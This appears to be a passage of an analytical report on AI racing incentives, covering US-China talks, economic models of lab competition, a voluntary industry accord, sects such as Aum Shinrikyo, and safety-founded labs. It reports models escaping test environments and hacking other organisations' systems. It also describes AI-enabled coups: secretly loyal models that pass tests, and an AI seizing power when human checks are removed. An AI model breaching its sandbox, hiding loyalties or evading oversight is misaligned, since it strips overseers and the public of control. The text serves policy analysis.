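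The belief can also help opponents of safety measures within each country and make it harder for supporters to argue for them. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". At a meeting in Shanghai the following year, a Chinese participant complained that America's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Transformer reports both episodes, but neither proves that talk of a race changed a decision.

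The opposite mistake is also harmful, because in the table a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Governments therefore have reason to want reliable information about each other, and talks are one way to get it.

### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

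Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

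The most specific commitment came from the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by superintelligence, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower, and might leave out thousands of attacks in which a single drone chooses a single tank, all of which the first would cover. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

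Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's military commitment. China's published account contained only the general principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

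Even a written promise of human involvement would leave open how much a human has to do. It would cover both an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds and one who spends an hour checking the evidence. Each government would need the other's military records to know which kind of review its officers carry out, and neither has offered to share them.

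## Commercial goals

A company that doesn't want to cause harm can still spend too little on safety. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to test a new model for another six months. It alone would bear the losses from the delay, including lost sales and perhaps its lead. If the tests prevented a disaster, most of the benefit would go to other people, including its competitors, and they wouldn't pay for it.

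According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support. But a company that slowed down alone could lose its position to a rival. Critics suspect that the leaders also have a commercial motive for supporting a slowdown, because government limits could protect established companies from newcomers.

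### The dangerous period in Gan's model

Gan works out how much competition speeds up three laboratories during a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that automates the work of machine-learning engineers and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

A racing laboratory puts 45 per cent of its computing power into serving customers, 50 per cent into stronger models and 5 per cent into safety. Because the safety share is fixed, the laboratory can slow down only by moving computing power from stronger models to serving customers.

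Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and stronger models help with research. A racing laboratory takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish. Gan attributes three-quarters of the danger to those last 3 months.

A laboratory runs some risk every month it has a powerful AI system in use, and a further risk when it trains a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both risks. In the model, a year of research removes about 64 per cent of the risk at any later level of ability.

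A slower laboratory therefore spends longer with each dangerous model, but it knows more about safety when it reaches the next one. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, and in Gan's calculations even a common rule would not slow them down.

### Why each laboratory hurries

At the end of the period, each laboratory that has avoided catastrophe is worth something, and one of them also wins the prize of commercial leadership. Gan assumes that this prize makes up half of the total value. For example, each laboratory might be worth $100 billion, with another $300 billion for the leader.

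Arriving early helps a laboratory win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three arrive together. If all three arrive a year earlier, nobody's chances change. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to hurry only when the three decide separately.

The hazard externality adds to this pressure. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss, so it ignores two-thirds of the loss its speed could cause. Laboratories also prefer to receive money sooner, which gives them a small reason to hurry even when they decide together.

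Gan combines these forces into a hurdle, the amount of danger that one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For a racing laboratory,

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future money, κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π (pi) is the prize's share of the total value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

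Three laboratories deciding together would accept a month's delay if it removed 0.25 per cent of hazard. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much, so the first term is 0.75 per cent. The contest adds a second term of 7.5 per cent. The total is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times what the laboratories would require if they decided together.

### How much the contest and the externality contribute

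The common rule that extends the period from 18 to 69 months allows the laboratories to use only 0.06 per cent of their computing power for stronger models. Work on those models can still continue because computing power keeps doubling, and after 69 months each laboratory has about 2,900 times as much as it started with.

Gan also calculates what happens when only one of the two forces is present:

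| Forces present | Computing power for stronger models | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total improvement from removing both the contest and the externality. Removing the externality first lowers the chance from 75 to 33 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent of the improvement to the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the improvement.

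The order matters because the forces multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

These shares also depend on how dangerous the period is. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the improvement if Gan removes it first and 20 per cent if he removes it second. The average is 44 per cent, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

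All these figures are illustrative. They start from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest that would make laboratories race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore can't show that real companies are in such a race. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

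The model also leaves out customer revenue during the period, which might give a laboratory a reason to sell its current AI model for longer. It also assumes that governments could enforce a rule that allows almost no research for years. A more modest rule would still help. If the laboratories could delay by no more than 12 months, the best common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

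### What carries over to narrow AI

Gan's model covers general AI systems that speed up AI research, so its numbers don't apply to a race for one narrow use. A better program for predicting protein structures, for example, doesn't build its own successor, and its failure wouldn't destroy every company in the field.

Commercial competition can also discourage safety testing. Suppose three companies are competing for a government contract for software that finds weaknesses in computer networks. If one skips two months of testing and wins, it gains the whole contract, but the government only gets the software two months sooner. The other companies together lose as much as the winner gains. Each company therefore has a reason to test less than the three would if they decided together.

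The hazard externality also applies here when an accident harms people other than the seller. If criminals stole software that finds security weaknesses and used it against hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of the damage. Rival companies might suffer too, if customers stopped trusting all such software. But if the software simply failed to find weaknesses, the seller would lose the contract and bear much of the harm. Companies therefore have stronger commercial reasons to prevent failures that lose them contracts than accidents that mostly harm others.

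Many of the strongest cyber tools are now general models, so a company that hurries its next general model also hurries whatever cyber abilities come with it.

### Whether companies can restrain one another

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gan that a race with more companies is riskier. In both models, more rivals give each company more reason to hurry. Each new laboratory in Gan's model brings its own chips, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

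The two models differ more on what one careful company can achieve. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* explains that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one company can convincingly promise to be more cautious, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off.

Gan finds a weaker effect. If one laboratory cuts its research on stronger models from 50 per cent of its computing power to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. The others barely respond to a small cut, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller. A company considering promising such a cut would need to know how its rivals would react, and in these models even the direction of the reaction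 can vary.

In both models, companies choose once how to divide their resources. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race continues over time, and each company can respond if the other stops holding back. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as the companies could. A year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 20 per cent, and a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent. Once the leader moves ahead of safety research, both companies face a constant yearly risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

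If both leading companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster. They will race if the yearly risk is below 5 per cent, because the extra growth is worth more than the risk. Above 5 per cent, each would prefer that both hold back. But a company that holds back while its rival races gives up about 10 percentage points of growth a year, so between 5 and 10 per cent either racing or restraint can last. Above 10 per cent, racing can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

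Self-interested companies might therefore restrain themselves without any rule. In Gan's model, however, a voluntary pledge fails because each laboratory gains by breaking it. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could reveal how capable unreleased models are.

Better safety research also has different effects in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes restraint easier because a company that keeps pace with safety research can move faster. In Gan's model, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by racing harder, so danger still falls, but by 26 to 34 per cent less than it otherwise would.

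### When competition pays for safety

Companies have a stronger incentive to prevent harms when they bear the losses themselves. In Tsoy's model, a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. If it has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it can take customers from its rivals.

Those extra customers are a gain for the agency but a loss for its rivals, so competition raises safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and doubling safety training data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency pays for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would be best for the industry.

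More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because it also lowers each agency's profits, so each has less to gain from reducing its costs. In Tsoy's model, total safety investment can fall as the number of competitors rises.

The supplier's safety work helps every agency, but the supplier receives only the share of the benefit that it can negotiate in its fee. Suppose it receives half, and quadrupling its safety data makes that data only twice as useful to the agencies. If the agencies pay a subscription and also do their own safety training, the supplier collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies can make up the difference themselves, but at a higher cost. If they rely entirely on the supplier, its underinvestment can make the product less safe.

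The difference between Tsoy's model of lesser harms and Gan's model of catastrophe comes largely from who bears the losses from an accident. A travel agency whose chatbot gives one bad answer can lose customers and then improve the chatbot. After a global catastrophe, no customers would be left to punish the laboratory that caused it or to switch to its careful rivals. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to be most useful against frequent mistakes that customers can notice and trace to one company. Mistakes by an AI system that reads medical scans fit this description if hospitals check its results, but failures of a secret cyber weapon sold to one government fit it much less well.

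### How much safety would be worth paying for

The models of racing companies compare what each company does with what would be best for the industry. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead asked what would be worthwhile for the people who bear the risk. He used the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its gross domestic product in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk.

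In the main example, Jones assumes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the United States should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones placed no value on future generations in these calculations. When he counted one future generation the size of the present population, the main estimate rose from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

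A simpler check with Jones's own figures gives less support to these high estimates. In the main example, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so the reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000 per person. The model seems to reach a different answer because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which understates that cost about tenfold.

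Heavy spending is therefore justified only if the risk is larger or safety research is more effective. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk were 5 per cent, spending a year's GDP on safety research would bring benefits worth $125,000 a person, well above its cost.

Smaller programmes are much easier to justify. Lowering the risk by one thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total. A $1 billion safety programme that achieved this would be an excellent investment, even if spending 15.8 per cent of GDP would not be.

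### What companies and others spend

Spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. One per cent of American GDP would be about $290 billion a year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026. If OpenAI spent $30 billion on safety within a year, that would be only about 0.1 per cent of American GDP.

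A more exact total depends on what counts as safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it easier to sell, so a company could call the work safety or product development. The company also has to decide how to price the chips its safety researchers use. Public spending includes the budgets of bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and charitable spending includes grants to independent researchers. If a charity or government pays a company to test a model, adding company, public and charitable spending together could count the same money twice. Gan's 5 per cent can't be used as the total, because it is an assumed share of computing power and not any company's budget.

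Evidence about what companies do for safety is better than evidence about what it costs them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, although most such efforts remain voluntary. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. These examples show that companies invest in some protection against catastrophic misuse, but not whether they invest enough.

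### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

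1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

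The concern about hacking followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and places no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open turning the controls into law later.

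Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because a laboratory would gain as much from speed as before, but it might still reduce the danger by leading laboratories to put more effort into safety. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by putting the other 75 per cent into stronger models, leaving nothing for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

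A fall from 75 to 54 per cent would still be a large improvement. But the accord doesn't require any company to multiply its safety effort by five, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well auditors or board committees find problems. An auditor who found a serious fault before release could prevent harm without changing the company's speed.

The accord's supporters think it can build trust and make companies take responsibility. Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that safety was how companies earned trust. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei signed too, but called the accord only "a start".

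There is also an economic argument for audits. If all six companies pay for similar audits, the expense doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. Audits could help customers choose safer products, which would strengthen the incentive that Tsoy describes. And if auditors told rival companies how capable each other's unreleased models were, the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model could be easier to sustain.

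The second and third benefits depend on auditors sharing what they learn, but the accord doesn't require them to publish their results. The first depends on who takes part, and the six signatories don't include Amazon, which released its own model two months later, or any Chinese company. A signatory that finds the audits slow or expensive can still point to competitors that never promised to do them.

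A law could impose the four layers on every company operating in the United States and punish those that ignored them, but each company would still be free to choose its speed. A limit on speed would be harder to introduce, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back production. A law firm that Gan cites says that even the signatories' regular meetings about safety standards may raise competition concerns.

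## Sectarian and factional goals

A religious movement, an ideological group or a ruling faction may care about only a few thousand people. By contrast, a government that ignores harm to foreigners still has millions of citizens to protect, and a company that ignores the public still needs customers. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it would save about 8 million people, including 340,000 Americans, but only ten members of a sect of 10,000.

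That comparison exaggerates the difference, because each member of the sect still has a life to lose. A dictator who cared about nobody else could fear extinction as much as anyone. A group's small size matters more if its members expect to escape the disaster. Some creeds teach that a catastrophe is necessary or will spare the faithful. A group that believes this expects to lose little in a disaster, so it has very high enmity in the racing models.

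Secrecy also makes it harder for such groups than for governments or companies to have their work checked. Governments can employ thousands of people with security clearance, including inspectors, and companies can hire outside testers under confidentiality agreements. A group planning something illegal can't safely ask an outsider to check its work.

A ruling faction is harder to recognise, because it usually claims to act for the nation. Its goal differs from a national one when something, such as an army that obeys the courts, would strengthen the country but weaken the faction.

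### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, is the best-documented sect to have sought a technology of mass harm. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied its weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with the help of insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

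Shoko Asahara started Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1985 he was predicting an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and only members would survive it, and finally that Aum should hasten it. Bleek thinks the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes, triggered the last change.

Some Aum members had joined to prevent a catastrophe. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* (2015), an account of the Aum trials, describes a young man who told his parents, "I've got to prevent Armageddon." He was later sentenced to death for his part in the murder of a lawyer's family and in an earlier sarin attack. Aum's original aim would have been a poor basis for predicting what the group did ten years later.

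Aum had considerable resources. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. According to CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo*, it recruited students and graduates, often from elite families. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) estimates that it spent tens of millions of dollars on its weapons programme.

The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (1999) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sarin attack in the town of Matsumoto nine months earlier had killed seven. Aum's biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. Aum's attacks fell far short of the apocalypse that Asahara wanted.

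### Why Aum fell short

Bleek attributes the failure of the biological programme as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Aum's members were drawn to ideas from science fiction, such as giant mirrors in space, and gave little attention to technical problems. In 1990 they tested one of their biological products on mice, which showed no ill effects, but they still sprayed large amounts of it around Tokyo.

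Secrecy made the work harder. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers because investigators might trace its purchases, and it probably never obtained dangerous biological material. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, Aum concluded that a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons facilities. It didn't resume the biological programme until 1992.

Aum also hurried because it feared the police. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara ordered the subway attack only two days in advance, probably to head off a raid. Aum was careless with its own members' safety too. When members tried to kill the leader of a rival sect in March 1994, their equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the people operating it.

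Aum Shinrikyo's emphasis on obedience discouraged members from pointing out mistakes. The group taught them that Asahara's instructions were always correct and that doubt showed a lack of spiritual progress, so they hid the doubts they couldn't suppress. Rosenau (2001) argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that cult-like groups may be the least suited to work as complex as developing biological weapons, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere damages scientific judgement.

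Yet obedience also made the subway attack possible. The five men who released the sarin, a physician and four trained scientists, knew what it would do and released it anyway. The same obedience kept Asahara from getting reliable advice from his educated followers about whether his plans would work.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Aum's incompetence protected the public because its weapons had to work to do harm. A careless group with a powerful AI system could still be dangerous, because the system might be competent enough to act on its own but pursue something the group never intended.

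The technologies also spread differently. Aum had to learn practical skills that it couldn't get from books. An AI developer, however, can put most of the necessary skill into a model that anyone can copy, so a disorganised group can use a model that it couldn't have built itself.

Aum also had no competitor for the same weapons. It hurried largely because of Asahara's beliefs and its fear of the police. The case therefore can't confirm the racing models, but it does show that an actor can neglect precautions without a rival.

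Aum is a single, very strange case. Researchers know so much about it partly because police caught its members and prosecutors indicted 192 of them. A more patient group that kept its secrets would be harder to study.

### Militant groups' use of AI

In 2025 and 2026, militant groups used AI mainly to make propaganda. According to Subrahmanian's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Islamic State Khorasan Province, an Islamic State branch active in Afghanistan, has reportedly trained its propagandists in AI since 2023. A video showed a computer-generated newsreader reporting on a May 2024 attack in the Afghan province of Bamiyan. In *Making nightmares into reality*, Klepper (2025) found that militant groups were experimenting with AI even though they weren't sure how to use it.

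Other reported uses are closer to combat. DW reported in July 2026 that researchers believed JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, had used AI to help modify its drones. Indian investigators allege that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used ChatGPT and YouTube for help with explosives. *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, September 2026) discusses how the Nigerian group Boko Haram was using AI to become more deadly. Outsiders piece these cases together from messages, interviews and criminal charges, so they may have missed other uses or misjudged how much AI helped.

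The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) finds little evidence that AI has made terrorists much more capable. Terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to obtain, and they rarely work at the frontier of knowledge. A group's beliefs can also limit how much it relies on AI. Supporters of jihadi groups, which value traditional religious authority, may distrust religious material written by a machine. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, warn against assuming that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully.

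No known militant group is likely to lead in any important field of AI. According to Subrahmanian, Hugging Face offered 368,944 downloadable text-generation models in May 2026. A militant group could use any of them, but so could its enemies. To gain a lead, it would have to build something better, which takes money, skilled staff and computing power. If Aum's weapons programme cost $50 million, that was one six-hundredth of what OpenAI was trying to raise in September 2026, or about one three-hundredth after adjusting for inflation.

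A group doesn't need a lead in AI to do harm, however. Subrahmanian expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, which could still lead to many deaths. A future model might help a group like Aum overcome some of its weaknesses, although members who ignored their own test results might also ignore a model's advice. But the ability to kill many people wouldn't give a group the control over other AI projects that Turchin's argument requires.

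### Capturing a state or company

A faction without the resources to build leading AI might instead take over an institution that has them. Aum tried to enter parliament and failed, but other factions have taken control of great powers. In 1917 the Bolsheviks, a party with a few hundred thousand members, seized power in Russia. They still needed people outside the party, so their Red Army employed tens of thousands of former tsarist officers and assigned political commissars to watch them.

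Turchin warned about corrupt governments, and he also thought that narrow AI could help private interests win power through elections. His example was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used personal data to target voters in 2016. But the Combating Terrorism Center's article describes fears of mass persuasion through such targeting as "drastically overblown".

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more direct route in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They argue that AI could eventually do the work of the people whose cooperation a small group now needs to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and a plot can fail if they refuse to help. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

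A head of state might commission military AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Soldiers could still object, but their objections would matter less as AI took over more of their work.

People inside an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests and ordinary use, then help them when they tried to seize power. By then, governments and armies might be using it widely. If the company also used the model to train its successors, the model could make them loyal to the same people.

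A few insiders might also keep the company's strongest model to themselves. They could run many copies of it as strategists, hackers and weapons designers without having to persuade human experts to join them. A lead in cyber operations or weapons design could then matter even if the rest of the company didn't know about it.

The argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power. The plotters would also need machines that could use force, or enough people willing to use it for them. Other companies, branches of government and foreign states might have comparable AI and use it to resist. No such coup is publicly known, so the argument is a forecast. Evidence about sects is also thin and comes mainly from groups that never controlled a leading AI project.

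### Safety as loyalty

A faction that planned to rule through AI would have a strong reason to prevent the AI from turning on it. But its safety priorities would differ from those of the people it wanted to rule:

| Safety work | Value to the faction |
|---|---|
| Making AI follow its instructions reliably | High |
| Finding hidden aims in an AI system | High, if the faction controls the search |
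| Training AI to refuse illegal orders | Negative, since the AI might refuse the faction |
| Preventing harm to outsiders | Low, unless it threatens the faction |

A method for detecting hidden aims in AI systems could help a faction find a system that was plotting against it, but it could also help an independent auditor find a system that was secretly loyal to the faction. The faction would therefore have reason to fund the research but deny auditors access to its own systems.

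A faction might still end up with an unsafe system. A reply posted under *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would also make it easier for an AI with its own aims to take power, because they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has such aims, and human officials would stop it nine times out of ten, the chance that it takes power is 1 per cent. If the plotters replace those officials with copies of the same AI, the chance could rise to 10 per cent.

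Secrecy would make the problem worse. If 200 people test a company's model but only five know about its secret loyalty, only those five can check whether the loyalty works as intended. Aum faced a similar restriction. About a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the attacks and other serious crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were working on.

A faction that already ruled openly could employ many more testers, and it might spend heavily on keeping AI under control, particularly if it expected to rule for decades. So a sectarian goal doesn't always lead to the low safety spending implied by Turchin's argument, but it can direct the money towards protecting the faction.

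Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. These measures would make AI safer for most people, but a faction seeking sole control would have reason to oppose all of them.

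## Projects founded for safety

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders of both wanted to build powerful AI themselves so that its arrival would go well for everyone. The two companies now compete for customers, staff and investors, so their history is the best available evidence on whether developers keep a safety aim under competition.

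### What a safety aim would change

A project that cared only about preventing harm would be content to let a careful rival win. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI feared that late-stage work on AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

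A project founded for safety would share its safety findings, even with rivals. A method that stops a model from deceiving its testers prevents the same harm whichever company uses it, but a method for making models more capable could help a careless rival win. In its charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its ordinary research over time and share more of its safety work. Safety work and ordinary research are hard to separate in practice, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

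Stopping at signs of danger is harder, since a project that stops can lose its lead. Choosing the signs in advance helps, because once a company has spent a billion dollars on a model, its staff will find it easier to explain away a worrying test result.

A safety project would seek only as much power as it needs to prevent a catastrophe. A treaty might be enough if every laboratory would accept inspections. But if some would never agree to them, and a single secret laboratory could destroy the world, prevention might require power over every laboratory. Turchin followed this second argument to its conclusion.

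### The AI Nanny plan

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system that would watch over humanity and delay superintelligence until people understood it better. Turchin objected that the nanny would itself be superintelligent, so its makers would first have to solve the problem they wanted to postpone. He looked for a simpler version that used only narrow AI.

Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe. Ordinary engineering caution then rules out building one, just as nobody would want a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction. But a cautious country can't stop the others from trying, and he thought worldwide cooperation unlikely. His plan has four steps:

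1. A state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, and makes sure that it really has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up worldwide surveillance, which Turchin calls AI Police, to watch for dangerous AI research and for biological and nuclear threats.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it continue slowly along a safe path.

The AI Police would have to identify everyone capable of building a superintelligence and monitor every research centre where they might do it. This would be easier for a state that had won its advantage by reading everyone's secrets, because it could use the same system to monitor researchers. If the advantage came from better nuclear strategy instead, the state would have to invent the surveillance afterwards, and quickly.

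Turchin writes that the plan "is not what we recommend" and describes it as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He would much prefer that all countries form a United Nations committee for preventing global risks. But his refusal to recommend the plan is less firm than it first appears, because he thinks even this committee would need AI Police and concludes that narrow AI could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

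Turchin himself objected that the plan amounts to starting a war against the whole world, and that only a superintelligence could make the attacker certain of winning. He warned that success could create a totalitarian government that sank into corruption and eventually failed catastrophically, and that its opponents might turn to terrorism on a similar scale. He also worried that nobody would watch the people who run the system, and suggested that transparency for everyone might work better than central control.

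Good motives at the start wouldn't remove the danger of abuse. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that control of the AI Police would pass to people who want it for something else, the chance of this happening within 35 years would be about 50 per cent. Other states also couldn't check the motive. A government that discovered the plan would see a rival preparing to conquer it, and would have the same reasons to resist whether the rival wanted to prevent superintelligence or only to rule.

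### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed anything like Turchin's plan, and OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also promised to help a safer rival, a commitment much more modest than Turchin's plan, but vague. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so if it distrusted every rival, it could keep the promise without ever acting on it.

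The charter also contained a reason to race. OpenAI argued that advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AI's effects on society, so it had to be "on the cutting edge" of the technology.

OpenAI once had a second check on its incentives, a cap on shareholders' returns. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said the cap was intended to keep it from chasing unlimited profit and releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the restructuring also removed "safely" from the mission statement. Removing the cap matters more, because investors who can earn without limit have more to gain from moving quickly.

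By then OpenAI had also prepared for a less careful rival, the opposite of the case in its charter. In April 2025 it wrote that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It added that it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective".

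A year later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new operating principles for OpenAI. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he did not repeat the promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. But OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June, so it had not formally withdrawn the promise.

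### The training pauses of 2026

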